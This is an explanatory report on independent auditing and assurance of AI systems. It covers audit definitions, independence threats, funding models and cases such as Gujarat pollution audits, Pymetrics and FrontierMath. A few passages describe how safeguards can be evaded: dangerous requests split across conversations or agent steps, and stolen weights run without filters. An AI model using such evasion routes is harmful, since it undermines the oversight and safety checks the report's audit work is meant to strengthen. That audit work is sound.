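# Independent third-party auditing and assurance of AI systems, including in health

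## What an AI audit is and who takes part

An AI audit is a check of an artificial intelligence system, or of an organisation that builds or runs one, against stated criteria, and it ends in a reported conclusion. Hospitals, companies and governments want audits because they depend on systems they can seldom inspect themselves, while the makers, who can inspect them, have a commercial interest in a good result. Little in the definition of an AI audit is specific to AI. ERA's *Audit*, a glossary page of the European Union Agency for Railways, reproduces the definition that ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, uses in all its management standards: a systematic, independent and documented process for gathering evidence and judging how far the auditee (the organisation under examination) fulfils the criteria.

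The practice is older than today's AI. *SB 813* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), an analysis of a bill on AI auditing, describes an audit of a flight-booking program that American Airlines introduced in the 1960s and extended to other airlines in the 1980s. The audit found that the program put American's own flights at the top of every search, even when they were longer or more expensive, and the airline's president told Congress that this was the competitive reason for building it. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) dates AI auditing as a field of research to a 2014 article by Christian Sandvig and colleagues. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, and academics and campaigners similarly investigated facial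 recognition, hiring software and online advertising. Audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are more recent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists among the first a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of the developer Anthropic's own report on sabotage risk.

### Two invented cases

Suppose a hospital is about to buy an alert that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software reads each patient's pulse, temperature and blood results from the electronic record, computes a risk score every hour, and pages a nurse when the score crosses a threshold. The vendor claims the alert flags 80 of every 100 patients who develop sepsis.

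Suppose also that a frontier developer is about to release a new model and claims that it adds no serious biological risk. The developer means, roughly, that the model would not bring anyone much closer to making a dangerous pathogen than they could get without it.

People who hear either claim may ask for proof, but they lack the data or the expertise to judge it.

### The parts of an audit

Accountants have the most detailed description of what such a proof must contain. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which writes the rules that accountants follow, lists five elements: a relationship between three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence, and a written report (IAASB, 2021). The three parties are the one responsible for the subject matter, the practitioner who examines it, and the people who will use the report. The responsible party may be one of the users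 but cannot be the only one. A developer that commissions a test and shows the result to nobody else has therefore not obtained an assurance report in this sense, however good the test. The users can still belong to the same organisation as the responsible party. ICAEW's *The five elements*, a guide from the English and Welsh accountants' institute, allows a company's management to be the responsible party and its board the user.

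Applied to the two cases, the parts look like this:

| Part | Sepsis alert | Biological-risk claim |
|---|---|---|
| Party making the claim | The vendor | The frontier developer |
| Auditor | A laboratory or university group with no stake in the sale | An outside evaluator with expertise in biosecurity |
| People relying on the result | The hospital's managers, clinicians and patients | Governments, business customers, insurers, the public |
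| Thing examined | The alert as it runs on the hospital's wards | The model, its safeguards, and the company's control over both |
| Criteria | Share of sepsis cases flagged, hours of warning, false alarms per true one, results for different groups of patients, each with a limit that the hospital sets in advance | A stated amount of added help to an attacker, over a stated baseline |
| Evidence | The alert's scores on the hospital's past records; a silent trial in which the alert runs but pages nobody; later, logs of pages and of what staff did | Tests with the safeguards on and off; trials comparing people who have the model with people who do not; the full internal risk report; security records; staff interviews |
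| Conclusion | Whether the alert stays within each limit at this hospital | Whether the evidence supports the claim, and under what assumptions |

Most of the difficulty is in the row for criteria. IAASB requires criteria to be relevant, complete, neutral, understandable, and reliable enough for different practitioners to reach similar results, and it rules out vague descriptions of expectations. The vendor's figure seems to meet this standard but is incomplete, because an alert that paged a nurse about every patient would flag 100 out of 100 sepsis cases. The criteria therefore also include limits on false alarms and on warning time.

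The developer's claim that its model "adds no serious risk" can't be audited as worded, because "serious" has no agreed size and "adds" needs a baseline, such as a search engine, a textbook, or the models already on sale. Brundage and colleagues name three sources an auditor can use for the missing definitions: the company's own safety policy, the applicable regulations, and the industry's best practice. The company's policy is the easiest to obtain, since California law already requires large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it. It is also the weakest standard of the three, because a developer can comply fully with a lax policy. A finding that the company followed its policy therefore doesn't show that the model adds no serious risk, though a company could easily blur the two in a press release.

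Secrecy makes biological weapons risk even harder to audit. Readers need to know the criteria to understand a conclusion, but developers withhold details of how they think someone might misuse a model to make a weapon, because those details could help someone do it. The IAASB permits criteria that only specified users may see, so a regulator could read the full report while the public reads a summary and has to take more of it on trust.

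The auditor can either check someone else's measurement, which accountants call an attestation engagement, or make the measurement itself, which they call a direct engagement. Recalculating the vendor's 80 per cent from the vendor's own patient data would be attestation, while running the alert over the hospital's records would be a direct engagement. In a June 2026 policy proposal quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic leans towards attestation for frontier models. An independent evaluator would receive the unredacted risk report, access to the developer's most capable models and answers to reasonable questions, and would then publish a review stating whether it disagrees with the report's main claims. With access to the models, the evaluator could presumably also run some tests of its own.

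### First, second and third parties

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) explains the conventional distinction between first-, second- and third-party audits. A first-party audit is a company's check of its own product, a second-party audit is done by someone with a contract at stake, and a third-party audit is done by an ostensibly independent body that takes on the work specifically to audit. A test of the sepsis alert by the vendor's engineers is a first-party check, while a test by the hospital's analysts before signing is a second-party one. In the biological case, the developer's own testers are the first party, a drug company that tries out the model before licensing it is the second, and an evaluator with no part in building or buying it is the third. Government inspectors also count as third parties, since ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026)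 classes statutory and regulatory audits as third-party, along with audits for certification (a formal statement that something meets a standard).

Sources draw the line between internal and third-party audits differently. Under ISO's definition, an audit is internal, or first-party, even when an outsider conducts it on the organisation's behalf, so a consultancy that a developer hires to advise its own managers is doing first-party work. Raji and colleagues observe that some people would call the same consultancy a third party, even though the auditee pays it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "third-party" for anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which read literally would include a colleague from another department.

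In the plainest sense, a third party is a body that neither made the AI system nor is buying or using it. Whether that body is also independent depends on other factors, including who pays it.

Journalists and academics who test a system uninvited fit this description, and they have found some of the worst faults on record. Raji and colleagues note that such work is not conventionally considered auditing. Mökander and colleagues count it as adversarial auditing, but they argue that auditing language models is feasible only with the developer's active cooperation. That seems right for the biological claim, because an uninvited tester can query the public product but cannot switch off its safeguards or examine versions that the company keeps for itself. The drawback of relying on cooperation is that the developer can withdraw access.

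### Evaluation, verification, audit and assurance

People in the field use "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely, sometimes as synonyms. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation running it, such as testing how well a new model answers questions about virology. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, for example that the model the evaluator tested is the same one the developer released. An audit systematically uses both to reach a conclusion about a claim or a standard, so a benchmark score with no criteria attached is only an evaluation.

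Mökander and colleagues distinguish compliance audits, which compare an organisation or system with a fixed standard, from risk audits, which are open-ended investigations of how a system works and what could go wrong. They argued in 2023 that compliance audits alone would not give adequate assurance for language models, partly because standards for these models had yet to emerge. The accountants object to investigations that begin without criteria because any conclusion is then open to individual interpretation. Both points hold, so a sensible auditor of the biological claim would first do the open-ended work to learn which dangers matter, and then set thresholds before running the tests that decide the conclusion.

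Assurance is the justified confidence that an outside check gives to people who rely on a claim, and by extension the work that produces that confidence. Kim and colleagues instead define assurance by contrast with audit. They say an audit looks at a system's outcomes, usually after deployment, and tends to be punitive, whereas assurance looks at processes as well as outcomes, continues through the system's whole life, and helps the developer improve. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for both. Their emphasis on improvement is in slight tension with the accounting practice from which they borrow the word "assurance", because IAASB classes advice for a client's own benefit as consulting and warns practitioners against labelling such a report "assurance" or "audit". Work that helps the client improve can still be assurance if the auditor's conclusion also reaches someone other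 than the client.

### A model, a system in use, an organisation

An auditor may examine a model alone, a system in use at one site, or the organisation that builds or runs it. Mökander and colleagues make similar distinctions for language models: model audits test the trained model before release, application audits test products that use it, and governance audits examine the developer's procedures, lines of responsibility and quality management. Their application audits can cover a product in general, but for a hospital the single site matters more, because two hospitals can run the same product and get different results.

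Audit findings can differ widely depending on what the auditor examines. In a hypothetical case, 100 patients develop sepsis. The model flags 80 of them on the vendor's archived data, and an auditor who examined only the model could truthfully report that figure. At the hospital, some blood results reach the software late, so it flags only 65 in time to be useful. The nurses, who already answer many alarms, act on 39 of those 65 pages. For 20 of the 39, a doctor had begun treatment before the page went out, so the alert changed the care of 19 patients.

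Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, describe audits for both of these weak points. One would check whether formatting errors enter patient records before they reach a diagnostic model, and another would study how physicians use the system's recommendations in triage. Such audits appear to be uncommon. Davis and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 57 per cent of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and 3 per cent the full system, and nearly two-thirds of the 58 publications they reviewed propose an audit method without applying an existing one. They also criticise a published audit of melanoma-detecting "systems" that measured only model-level figures such as sensitivity, the share of true cases that a model catches. Aerospace auditors are stricter and test the whole system when a requirement applies to the whole system. Davis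 and colleagues cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, as a failure of integration. The updated flight-control software went into service without adequate review, and the pilots had not been trained to counter its errors.

Brundage and colleagues, writing about frontier developers, call the mistake an abstraction error, which means treating a part as if it were enough to judge the whole. Their examples fit the biological claim closely. The auditor may test the flagship model while the company runs a research version with fewer safeguards internally. The developer may loosen a filter or connect a new tool a week after the test. A model that refuses a dangerous request in one conversation may still answer it when it is split into harmless-looking pieces across several conversations or the steps of an automated agent. If thieves copy the model's weights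 (the numbers that make up the trained model), they can run it without the filters that the auditor found effective.

A bad finding about a model does not prove that the system is dangerous either, because a model with a worrying amount of biological knowledge may pose little risk behind strong controls. A good finding about the organisation does not prove that its product works, since a vendor with exemplary procedures can still sell an alert that performs poorly on one hospital's patients.

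Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should focus mainly on the company as a whole. Several of them work for organizations that do such assessments and would gain from broader ones, but their argument can be judged without relying on their word, and it is hard to fault for a claim as broad as "no serious biological risk". It applies poorly to the hospital, which needs to know how the sepsis alert works on its own wards before it needs to know how the vendor is managed. They limit their proposal to developers and accept that high-risk settings need their own assessments. They add that an audit of a company building on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has also audited that model, which would apply to the sepsis vendor if its alert ran on a frontier model.

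Changing what is audited can also change the parties' roles. When the auditor examines the alert in use, the audit also covers the hospital's data feeds, staffing and alarm policy. The hospital, which began as the customer relying on the result, then becomes partly the auditee. A conclusion that the hospital could use would specify the software version, the alert threshold, the wards and the months of data. The equivalent conclusion for the developer would specify the model version, the safeguards in force, and any internal versions that the auditor did not see.

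## What makes an auditor independent

The case for using an outside auditor instead of trusting the developer's own testers rests on four premises: the developer knows more about its system than anyone else, it gains from favorable findings, the people who rely on those findings can't check them, and an outsider without a stake will report more truthfully. Each is plausible but faces serious objections.

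### Why use an outsider at all

The easiest premise to accept is that the developer knows more than the buyer. The sepsis vendor has the training data, the versions that failed and the complaints from other hospitals, while the buyer has only marketing material. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, call this a perennial problem, since an auditor must obtain information that the auditee controls and then verify it. This is also the main objection to an outside check, because the auditor starts out knowing almost as little as the customer. Raji and colleagues observe that the US Food and Drug Administration has largely deferred to companies' own benchmarks on limited past data when it assesses medical devices that use AI. The vendor's knowledge is therefore a reason for an outside check only if the auditor can obtain much of it.

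A company gains from good findings about its product, but it also loses when the product fails, through lawsuits, lost customers and bad press. A vendor that fears a lawsuit therefore has reason to look for sepsis cases its product missed. It has less reason to publish the faults it finds, and the incentive is weaker where the harm would fall on people who never bought the product, as in a biological attack. According to Raji and colleagues, Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, and Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Both cases fit this pattern, since the company's own staff had seen the problem and the company reportedly kept it quiet.

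Only some users can check claims about an AI system themselves. A teaching hospital with its own analysts can run the alert silently for three months and will learn more about its wards than a visiting auditor could. A small rural hospital can't do this, nor can patients, and very few organisations could test the claim about biological risk. More openness would help only partly, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, as Brundage and colleagues argue. A shared audit saves hundreds of hospitals from repeating the same work, though each still has to do its own local checks.

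The most doubtful premise is that an outsider with no stake reports more truthfully. Having no stake doesn't make an auditor competent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency that sells no facial recognition software, tested such software regularly for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. Raji and colleagues report that the agency measured these differences only after outside researchers had published their own audit, and that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Outsiders can also acquire a stake if they want the next contract or come to like the people they inspect. A campaigner or an ambitious academic may want a bad finding as much as the vendor wants a good one.

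Stein and colleagues describe a trade-off between independence and efficiency. The most independent auditors, such as public bodies and academics, may be slower and less flexible than private firms, but private firms do poor work when they share the auditee's interests. Across nine cases of auditing in high-risk US industries, they found that public bodies did more of the work where information was sensitive, checking was expensive, and the possible harm to outsiders was severe or uncertain. They did not measure how well the audits worked, so the pattern is evidence only of what governments chose.

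### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants' codes of ethics distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. An auditor is independent in fact when only the evidence influences the conclusion, and independent in appearance when a reasonable and informed outsider would see no reason to doubt this. An evaluator whose spouse owns shares in the developer may judge its model fairly and still not look independent. Another may look independent because they have no ties to the company, but be swayed by a private hope of working there. Because nobody can inspect an auditor's state of mind, rules about shares, fees and past employment mostly address independence in appearance.

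The codes list five threats to independence: self-interest, self-review, familiarity, advocacy and intimidation. All of them turn up easily in AI auditing.

A self-interest threat exists when the auditor stands to gain from a particular conclusion, as a small evaluator does if it earns half its income from one frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues note that the usual benchmark in other fields for worrying dependence on one client is 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. They suspect that auditors of frontier developers may be unable to stay below it, because there are so few developers to work for. They would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company under audit but only require the rest of the team to disclose theirs, because many of the experts own such shares. They would also forbid pay that depends on the result, but concede that this is not enough, because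 an auditor may still think that future work or continued access depends on a favourable finding. Even an evaluator that charges nothing therefore has a stake if its research needs the developer's next model.

Self-review means auditing one's own work. Suppose a consultancy designs a developer's filter for dangerous biology questions and later audits the company's safeguards. The main worry is that its auditors will tend to test the attacks its designers thought of, so the audit is likely to miss the same gaps as the design. A lesser worry is dishonesty, since the consultancy would rather not find that its filter fails. Brundage and colleagues want a strict boundary between assurance and consulting. This boundary is hard to draw because a good evaluator explains how a safeguard failed, and a sufficiently detailed explanation amounts to advice on the repair. One workable rule would let the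 evaluator describe the fault but not write the fix.

Familiarity can weaken an auditor's independence. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits that Raji and colleagues cite, auditors were more lenient towards suppliers they had inspected before. Frontier AI is also a small field, and people move between developers and evaluators. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period before someone who changes sides can take part in an audit. Where this would leave too few qualified people, Brundage and colleagues suggest using recent employees as subcontractors on a narrow technical question, but never to lead the audit. Regularly replacing auditors can limit familiarity, but an auditor who has spent two years learning a company's systems takes that knowledge with them.

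An advocacy threat arises when an auditor argues its client's case. If a university group tests the sepsis alert and then appears in the vendor's sales presentation, it has endorsed the product and will find it awkward to report a year later that performance has declined.

A developer can intimidate an evaluator by hinting that a different evaluator will get the next model, and a vendor can do so by threatening to sue. Groups that are financially independent can still face legal pressure. Raji and colleagues record a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying how Facebook delivers advertisements, and a legal threat from Instagram against the German group AlgorithmWatch.

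### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that auditors' incentives affect what they report comes from pollution audits of factories. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India. A 1996 court order required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor.

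The system had formal safeguards: the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit that would typically have cost around 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that many auditors were not taking all the measurements.

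The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to the audit rule in two industrial regions. The researchers put about half of them, at random, under new arrangements:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random fifth of the readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
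- In the second year the fee depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of those plants, without warning the auditors, so that they could compare reported pollution with true pollution under both systems.

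Under the old system, the reports were close to worthless. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the legal limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, and that 73 per cent were just below it, at 75 to 100 per cent of the limit. But the back-checks found 59 per cent over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new arrangements cut these false readings by about 80 per cent, but auditors still placed 39 per cent of particulate readings just under the limit, where the back-checks found 14 per cent.

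Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned them to. The improvement therefore can't be due only to more honest firms joining the scheme. Auditors with the same training and employer reported more truthfully when their income no longer depended on the plant.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The fall was mainly in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator enforced the limit. It seldom took severe action against plants slightly over the limit, but when a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70 per cent of its actions were closure notices or orders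 to cut off utilities. Part of the average difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The new system does seem to have reduced pollution, but the size of the reduction is less certain.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this pay mattered, though the researchers did not randomise it separately. They also argue that the changes depend on each other, because auditors could take a higher fee without doing better audits if nobody back-checked them, and a lenient auditor could still attract customers if plants were not randomly assigned. They put the cost at roughly $1,300 per plant and the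 benefit, very tentatively, at $7,300, and they warn that back-checkers might collude with auditors over a longer period.

### Bias that the auditor doesn't notice

Many of Gujarat's auditors were apparently making numbers up, but an auditor who means to be fair can also lean towards the client. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29 per cent of the time, and the second 21 per cent. The auditors had nothing at stake, and they had reason to be careful because they had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, which had just collapsed in a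 scandal, and the title of their consent form mentioned auditor independence and bias. However, the difference is modest, and when the same auditors gave their own valuations, the gap between the groups was not statistically significant.

In two further experiments, members of the public played the buyer and the seller of a fictional company, each with an adviser. After advising their clients, the advisers privately estimated the company's value, with a bonus for coming close to an expert panel's valuation of $14 million. In the first of these experiments, the sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' valuation. The bias persisted when advisers received a fixed fee and, in the other experiment, when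 they never met their clients.

These two experiments are limited evidence about auditors. Each had only 56 advisers across six groups, so a moderate benefit from fixed fees could have gone undetected. The advisers had also taken a side before they judged, which an auditor is not supposed to do. The results are most relevant to the advocacy threat, where they are discouraging because even a bonus for accuracy did not undo the effect of having argued for a client.

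Disclosing an auditor's conflict of interest may not help much. Management And Accounting Web summarises an article in which Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Moore argue that investors cannot properly allow for a disclosed conflict, and that disclosure could make the auditor more biased.

The laboratory results seem to conflict with those from Gujarat, where changing the auditors' pay and terms helped a great deal. But the laboratory advisers who received a fixed fee were still attached to a client, whereas in Gujarat the plant could no longer choose its auditor and a second team repeated some of the measurements. The tasks also differed, because a pollution reading has a right answer that someone else can check within days, while how to account for an unusual asset is a matter of judgement, and biased auditors may sincerely believe they are impartial.

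### What carries over to AI

AI audits include both kinds of task. Counting how many sepsis cases an alert flagged at one hospital is much like taking a pollution reading. A second laboratory could re-score a random fifth of the records if the vendor kept the tested version of the software available. A common pool could pay both laboratories. There are many hospitals and a fair number of university groups able to do the work, so random assignment looks practical. Gujarat's design could carry over with few changes.

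It fits the frontier developer's claim less well. Whether a model gives an attacker "serious" added help is closer to the accountants' ambiguous cases, so a back-check would produce a second opinion rather than a true value. A second team could still rerun individual tests, which would catch invented or careless results. Random assignment would also achieve less, because there are so few developers and qualified evaluators that each evaluator can expect to assess the same company again. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, but longer assignments also let the auditor and client grow more familiar with each other.

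The fall in emissions depended on a regulator that punished the worst offenders. If no regulator, customer or insurer acts on an AI audit, better incentives for the auditor might make the report more truthful without making the product safer. The lesson that carries over most firmly is that choosing auditors of good character is no substitute for arranging their work so that they don't lose business by being honest.

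### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen was a third-party auditor with trained staff and a reputation to protect, yet its client Enron, a US energy company, overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Enron paid the firm for consulting as well as auditing, and Raji and colleagues report a widespread belief that these fees, together with the fear of losing such a lucrative client, contributed to the reckless accounting. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, and the firm collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

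*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) proposes that the financial scandals of the Andersen era came from "moral seduction" rather than deliberate dishonesty. The term means that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because the threat of prison may deter an accountant who is considering fraud but does little about a bias that the accountant can't see.

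Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit, required the lead partner on each audit to rotate, and created a board to oversee audit firms. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The law reduced the risk that auditors would review their own work and some of the risk that they would grow too familiar with their clients, but it left the largest self-interest threat in place because companies still chose and paid their auditors.

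AI auditing could easily repeat the arrangement, since a consultancy that helps a hospital or developer install AI is well placed to offer an audit too. Banning firms from selling both at once might not be enough. Raji and colleagues cite research in which financial auditors did poorer audits for clients who were willing to buy other services from them later.

### The cooperative audit of Pymetrics

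The hiring company Pymetrics is a harder case, because its auditors anticipated most of these problems. Pymetrics sold software that had job applicants play online games and compared their play with that of a client's successful employees. It claimed that every model it released complied with the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which the lowest group pass rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest. In 2020 it paid a team at Northeastern University to check this claim. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) calls the arrangement a "cooperative audit", in which a willing company gives outsiders privileged access to its code and data. The team found that the code applied the rule correctly, and they could not get a biased model past its checks by feeding in manipulated data.

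Wilson and colleagues expected people to say that Pymetrics had bought the result of their audit, so they published the contract and the budget. Pymetrics paid the university in full, through a grant, before it heard the findings. The auditors kept their tests secret from the company and had the final say over what they published, though they promised it 30 days to fix any problem before they discussed it in public. They also defend accepting payment, arguing that if only unpaid audits count as objective, few people will be able to afford to do them and graduate students will end up working for nothing.

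This is a better defence than most paid auditors could offer, and it answers the self-interest threat fairly well. It does less to make the audit look independent, since four Pymetrics employees co-wrote the paper, although according to a note in it they neither wrote nor altered the audit's methods or results. The larger weakness is the audit's scope, which the two sides set by contract. The auditors agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or examine combined groups such as Black men. They also left out whether the games predict job success and how the company rechecked models already in use. Raji and colleagues object that letting the company help frame the questions compromised the audit's independence. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, a review of early audits of hiring software, concludes from the audits and the incentives behind them that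 auditing alone will not produce accountability.

Later evidence suggests that the exclusions mattered. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4.2 million applications that Pymetrics screened between December 2018 and December 2022. Overall, the software recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white ones, well within the four-fifths rule, under which each group's pass rate should be at least four-fifths of the top group's. But the US guidelines apply to each job separately. Among the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6 per cent showed adverse impact against them, meaning that their pass rate fell below the four-fifths threshold and the gap was too large to put down to chance.

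This does not show that the Northeastern team was wrong. The team had confirmed that Pymetrics tested its models before release on a reference group of earlier players, but a model can pass that test and still fail among the people who apply for a particular job. There is also no sign that the company's money changed the team's answers. However, the agreed scope left out how the models treated applicants in practice, which was the question that mattered most to them. Bommasani and colleagues also depended on Pymetrics for their data, but they chose their own questions, and their agreement gave the company no power to edit, restrict or veto the research.

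## How assessing bodies are paid and staffed

Pymetrics paid its auditors before it heard their findings, so it could not withhold the fee over a bad result, but it could still have declined to hire them again. Every way of paying for audits gives someone similar power over the auditor's income. It matters who can stop the funding, what the auditor might do to keep it, and whether the funding grows when more systems need checking.

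| Who pays | Who can stop the money | What the auditor may be tempted to do | Can it grow with demand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditee, by a fee | The company under audit | Go easy, in the hope of repeat business | Yes, because each new audit brings its own fee |
| The buyer, by a fee | The hospital or firm that wants the product | Tell a keen buyer what it wants to hear | Partly, since small buyers can't afford it |
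| Donors | Foundations and rich individuals | Study the risks that donors care about | Slowly, and not because a law requires more audits |
| Government | Ministers and legislators | Avoid embarrassing the government | Slowly, at budget time and within public pay scales |
| Members, by dues | Large members, by leaving | Set standards that members already meet | With the membership, not the number of systems |
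| All developers, by a levy into a pool that assigns auditors | The legislature and the pool's administrator | Please the administrator | Yes, if the levy can rise |
| Insurers | The insurer | Look mainly at losses the policy covers | Yes, where companies need insurance |

### Fees from the company or its customers

Frontier developers usually choose their own evaluators and pay the fee if there is one. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate packages of mortgage debt, and a bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency could try another. Risky securities received the highest grade, and investors relied on it. A frontier developer has few evaluators to choose from, but it can also go without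 an audit where no law requires one.

This model is attractive because it grows quickly. Large commercial firms will enter a market with paying clients, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic worked with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. Some specialists also charge. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others. It discloses which arrangement applied in every public report, and never accepts money that depends on the result.

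When the buyer pays the auditor, the vendor loses its leverage over the auditor. But if one hospital pays for a thorough audit of the sepsis alert, every other hospital would like to read it for free, so each has a reason to wait. Buyers aren't always neutral either, since a hospital manager who has already promised the board a new system may want reassurance more than information.

### Evaluators that live on donations

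METR has never accepted funding from an AI company. Its money comes from donations by foundations and individuals, and from a small contract with the European AI Office. Its donors include the UK government's AI Security Institute. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR wrote that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026.

METR has tightened its rules on donations from AI developers' employees. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in an earlier appeal for donations that METR would consider such gifts if the donors were not senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier developer.

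METR accepts free use of AI companies' models for research, engineering and evaluations. Losing this would raise its costs. METR could pay to replace some of the lost access, but donations can't buy access to models that a company hasn't released.

METR is unusually frank about how this dependence affects its work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information. The companies had no right to approve the published report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements, but each could have withdrawn silently at any point before it approved the release of its private information. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.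 It says the need for good working relationships with the companies influenced the design of the exercise and smaller decisions along the way. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in its account suggests they are wrong. None of the companies was paying METR, so a rule about fees would not have prevented these concessions.

AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, designs audits but does not sell them, though it plans some pilots. When AVERI launched in January 2026, Fortune reported that it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million. Brundage lists the donors in *The Launch of AVERI*. They include the AI Underwriting Company, which is an insurer, and several current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. No donor provides a majority of the money. Five developers, including OpenAI, where Brundage used to work, have offered free use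 of their models.

METR's current policy would rule out some of these gifts. AVERI's looser rule is easier to defend because AVERI doesn't normally judge particular companies. But it helps to write the standards by which others will judge those companies, and an insurer that specialises in AI stands to gain if audits become routine. In their paper, Brundage and colleagues ask developers for considerably more than they now accept, which is some evidence that the donations haven't made AVERI timid.

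A more basic weakness of donations is that they don't follow demand. If a new law doubled the number of audits, foundations would have no particular reason to double their grants. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* also calls philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for the job.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Secret funding can damage trust in an honest test. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of original, very hard mathematics problems that professional mathematicians had written for it. The best models could then solve about 2 per cent. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25 per cent. Around the same time, Epoch added a line to its paper on the benchmark thanking OpenAI for its support.

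Few people noticed until January 2025, when a user of the web forum LessWrong pointed out the line and wrote that many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake and should have bargained harder for the right to tell its contributors about OpenAI's role. Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing that role until around the launch of o3. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train models on them.

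Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this agreement. The public version of o3 scored about 10 per cent when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but it was not the version OpenAI had tested in December, and Epoch used a revised set of problems. But outsiders could not tell whether a score was contaminated, and they had learned of the funding too late to ask.

Epoch then published the terms of the deal and withheld the solutions to about 50 problems from the company, to check whether a model did suspiciously worse on those. It still works for developers, but its *Support Us* page lists clients and projects, including model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic in 2024. These measures seem about right for a benchmark, but an auditor who has to decide whether a model is safe exercises more judgement, which withholding answers can't safeguard.

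### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in January 2026. They could say only that its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had substantially fewer resources. A publicly funded institute does not have to win customers, and it can investigate dangers that no buyer would pay to have studied.

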